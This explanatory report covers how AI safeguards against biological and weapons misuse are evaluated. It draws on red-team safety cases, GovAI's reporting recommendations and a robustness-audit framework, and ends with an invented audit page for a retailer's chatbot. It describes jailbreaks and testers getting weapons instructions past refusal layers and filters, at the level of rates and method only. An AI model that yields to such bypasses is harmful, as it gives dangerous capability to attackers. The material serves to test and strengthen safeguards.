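If the developer has set its threshold at £3 million, it can release the protected assistant. But a published universal jailbreak could cut the evasion time to almost nothing and raise the uplift towards £10 million.

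Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, and require the developer to correct the deployment within one month if forecast risk approaches the threshold. In a simulation with example values, risk exceeded the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because people needed time to make use of it. A month's delay would be too long for a harm that someone could cause within days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

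The written argument includes separate claims about presence and robustness. Two concern presence, namely that the developer will keep the safeguards in place and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product. The claims about robustness concern the red team, whose members must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and good reasons to try. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

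The evidence that the safeguards remain present is weaker. It consists of the developer's procedural commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a developer can lose a safeguard by accident. Repeatedly testing whether each layer is present would make this part of the argument much stronger.

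Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. In the example above, 40 attempts a year instead of 20 would double the uplift to £4 million and put it over the threshold, even though the safeguards would be just as strong. Readers should therefore see the red team's hours separately from the estimate in pounds, so they can substitute their own guess about the number of attempts.

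### Results for each deployment

The same model can be robust in one product and weak in another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by GovAI in 2026, makes seven recommendations that take this into account:

1. Report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which harmless prompts are blocked.
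2. Standardise reports of robustness, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological harm, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
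6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight where such programmes relax the restrictions on a model.

Reporting for each deployment matters most for the two findings. If a supplier's website has a filter that its programming interface lacks, a red-team result from the website will overstate the protection the hardware chain gets by building on the interface.

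Asking how well the model performs after a bypass is also useful. A jailbreak that produces confused, error-filled instructions is less dangerous than one that leaves the model as capable as before, but an attack success rate may count them equally.

GovAI's report points out that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not address the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results across all of these into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Levels would be convenient for buyers, but people could compare the number and ignore what the evaluators examined, as happened with Common Criteria. If GovAI's levels come into use, each should appear beside the separate results that produced it.

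### Requirements for robustness audits

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor's method should cover to support a robustness finding. The team screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and about 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Comments led the team to add a 44th requirement, on components and suppliers outside the organisation's control. This matters to the hardware chain, which did not train the model behind its chatbot and may not hear about every update.

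The team defines a robustness claim much like the testable claim about the chatbot. A robustness claim must identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the result that counts as good enough. The audit then judges whether the evidence supports that claim within a stated scope.

Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents and the company's own test results. Black-box access may be enough to test robustness against ordinary customers, but a presence finding for each layer will usually need outside-the-box access, which is another reason to plan the robustness test and the presence finding separately.

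Practitioners rated the requirements highly, which shows that they find them sensible. But nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is not known whether audits based on them catch more weaknesses. The team also counts resistance to noise, blurred images and other accidents as robustness. As with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a buyer worried about attackers therefore has to make sure that a robustness claim mentions attacks.

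### An audit page for the hardware chain's chatbot

Suppose the chain commissions a full audit of its weapons rule after its supplier updates the model. The auditor decides in advance that a refusal layer or filter counts as present if it stops at least 90% of plain violations and no more than 5% of harmless messages. To test the filter separately from the model, the auditor feeds it prepared replies. The first half of the invented page covers presence.

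| Layer | Route | Violations stopped | Harmless messages stopped | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals, with the filter off | Website and phone app | 94 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Present |
| Reply filter | Website | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Present |
| Reply filter | Phone app | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Missing |
| Account ban after ten blocked messages | Website | 5 of 5 test accounts banned | 0 of 5 ordinary accounts banned | Present |
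| Account ban after ten blocked messages | Phone app | Not tested | Not tested | Unresolved |

The second half covers robustness.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An untrained person who spends a weekend has less than a 5% chance of getting weapons instructions that would work |
| Configuration | Public website on 5 December 2026, with all layers on |
| Attackers | 12 people with no training in chemistry, who know how the filter works and may use jailbreaks they find or buy |
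| Budget | 16 hours and £200 each |
| Success criterion | A weapons specialist judges that the instructions would work |
| Result | 3 of 12 succeeded, so the success rate is above 7% with 95% confidence |
| Finding | Not robust against these attackers |
| Not covered | The phone app, and attackers with training in chemistry |
| Expiry | 5 March 2027, or earlier if the model, filter or instructions change or someone publishes a working jailbreak |

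Twelve testers were enough because disproving the claim takes far fewer testers than supporting it. If all 12 had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 22%, and the auditor would have had to write "unresolved" or find 47 more testers.

Once both claims have a verdict, each of the four possible combinations supports a different decision.

| | Robust against the stated attackers | Not robust against them |
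|---|---|---|
| All planned layers present | Keep the chatbot running until the finding expires | Restrict the chatbot, strengthen or replace the safeguards that failed, and repeat the attacks |
| A layer missing | Restore the layer by a fixed date, and find out what stopped the attackers without it | Take the chatbot offline, restore the layer, and repeat the attacks before paying for new safeguards |

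In the lower-left case, the attackers may have failed because another layer stopped them or because the model lacks the information they needed. The chain should include a check to determine which, since a model update could suddenly add the missing information.

The website belongs in the upper-right cell. The phone app has no robustness finding of its own, but it uses the same model with one less layer of protection, so the methods that worked on the website would probably work there too. The chain should take the app's chatbot offline. An engineer could reconnect its filter in an afternoon, but that would only make the app as robust as the website, which a quarter of the beginners broke in a weekend.
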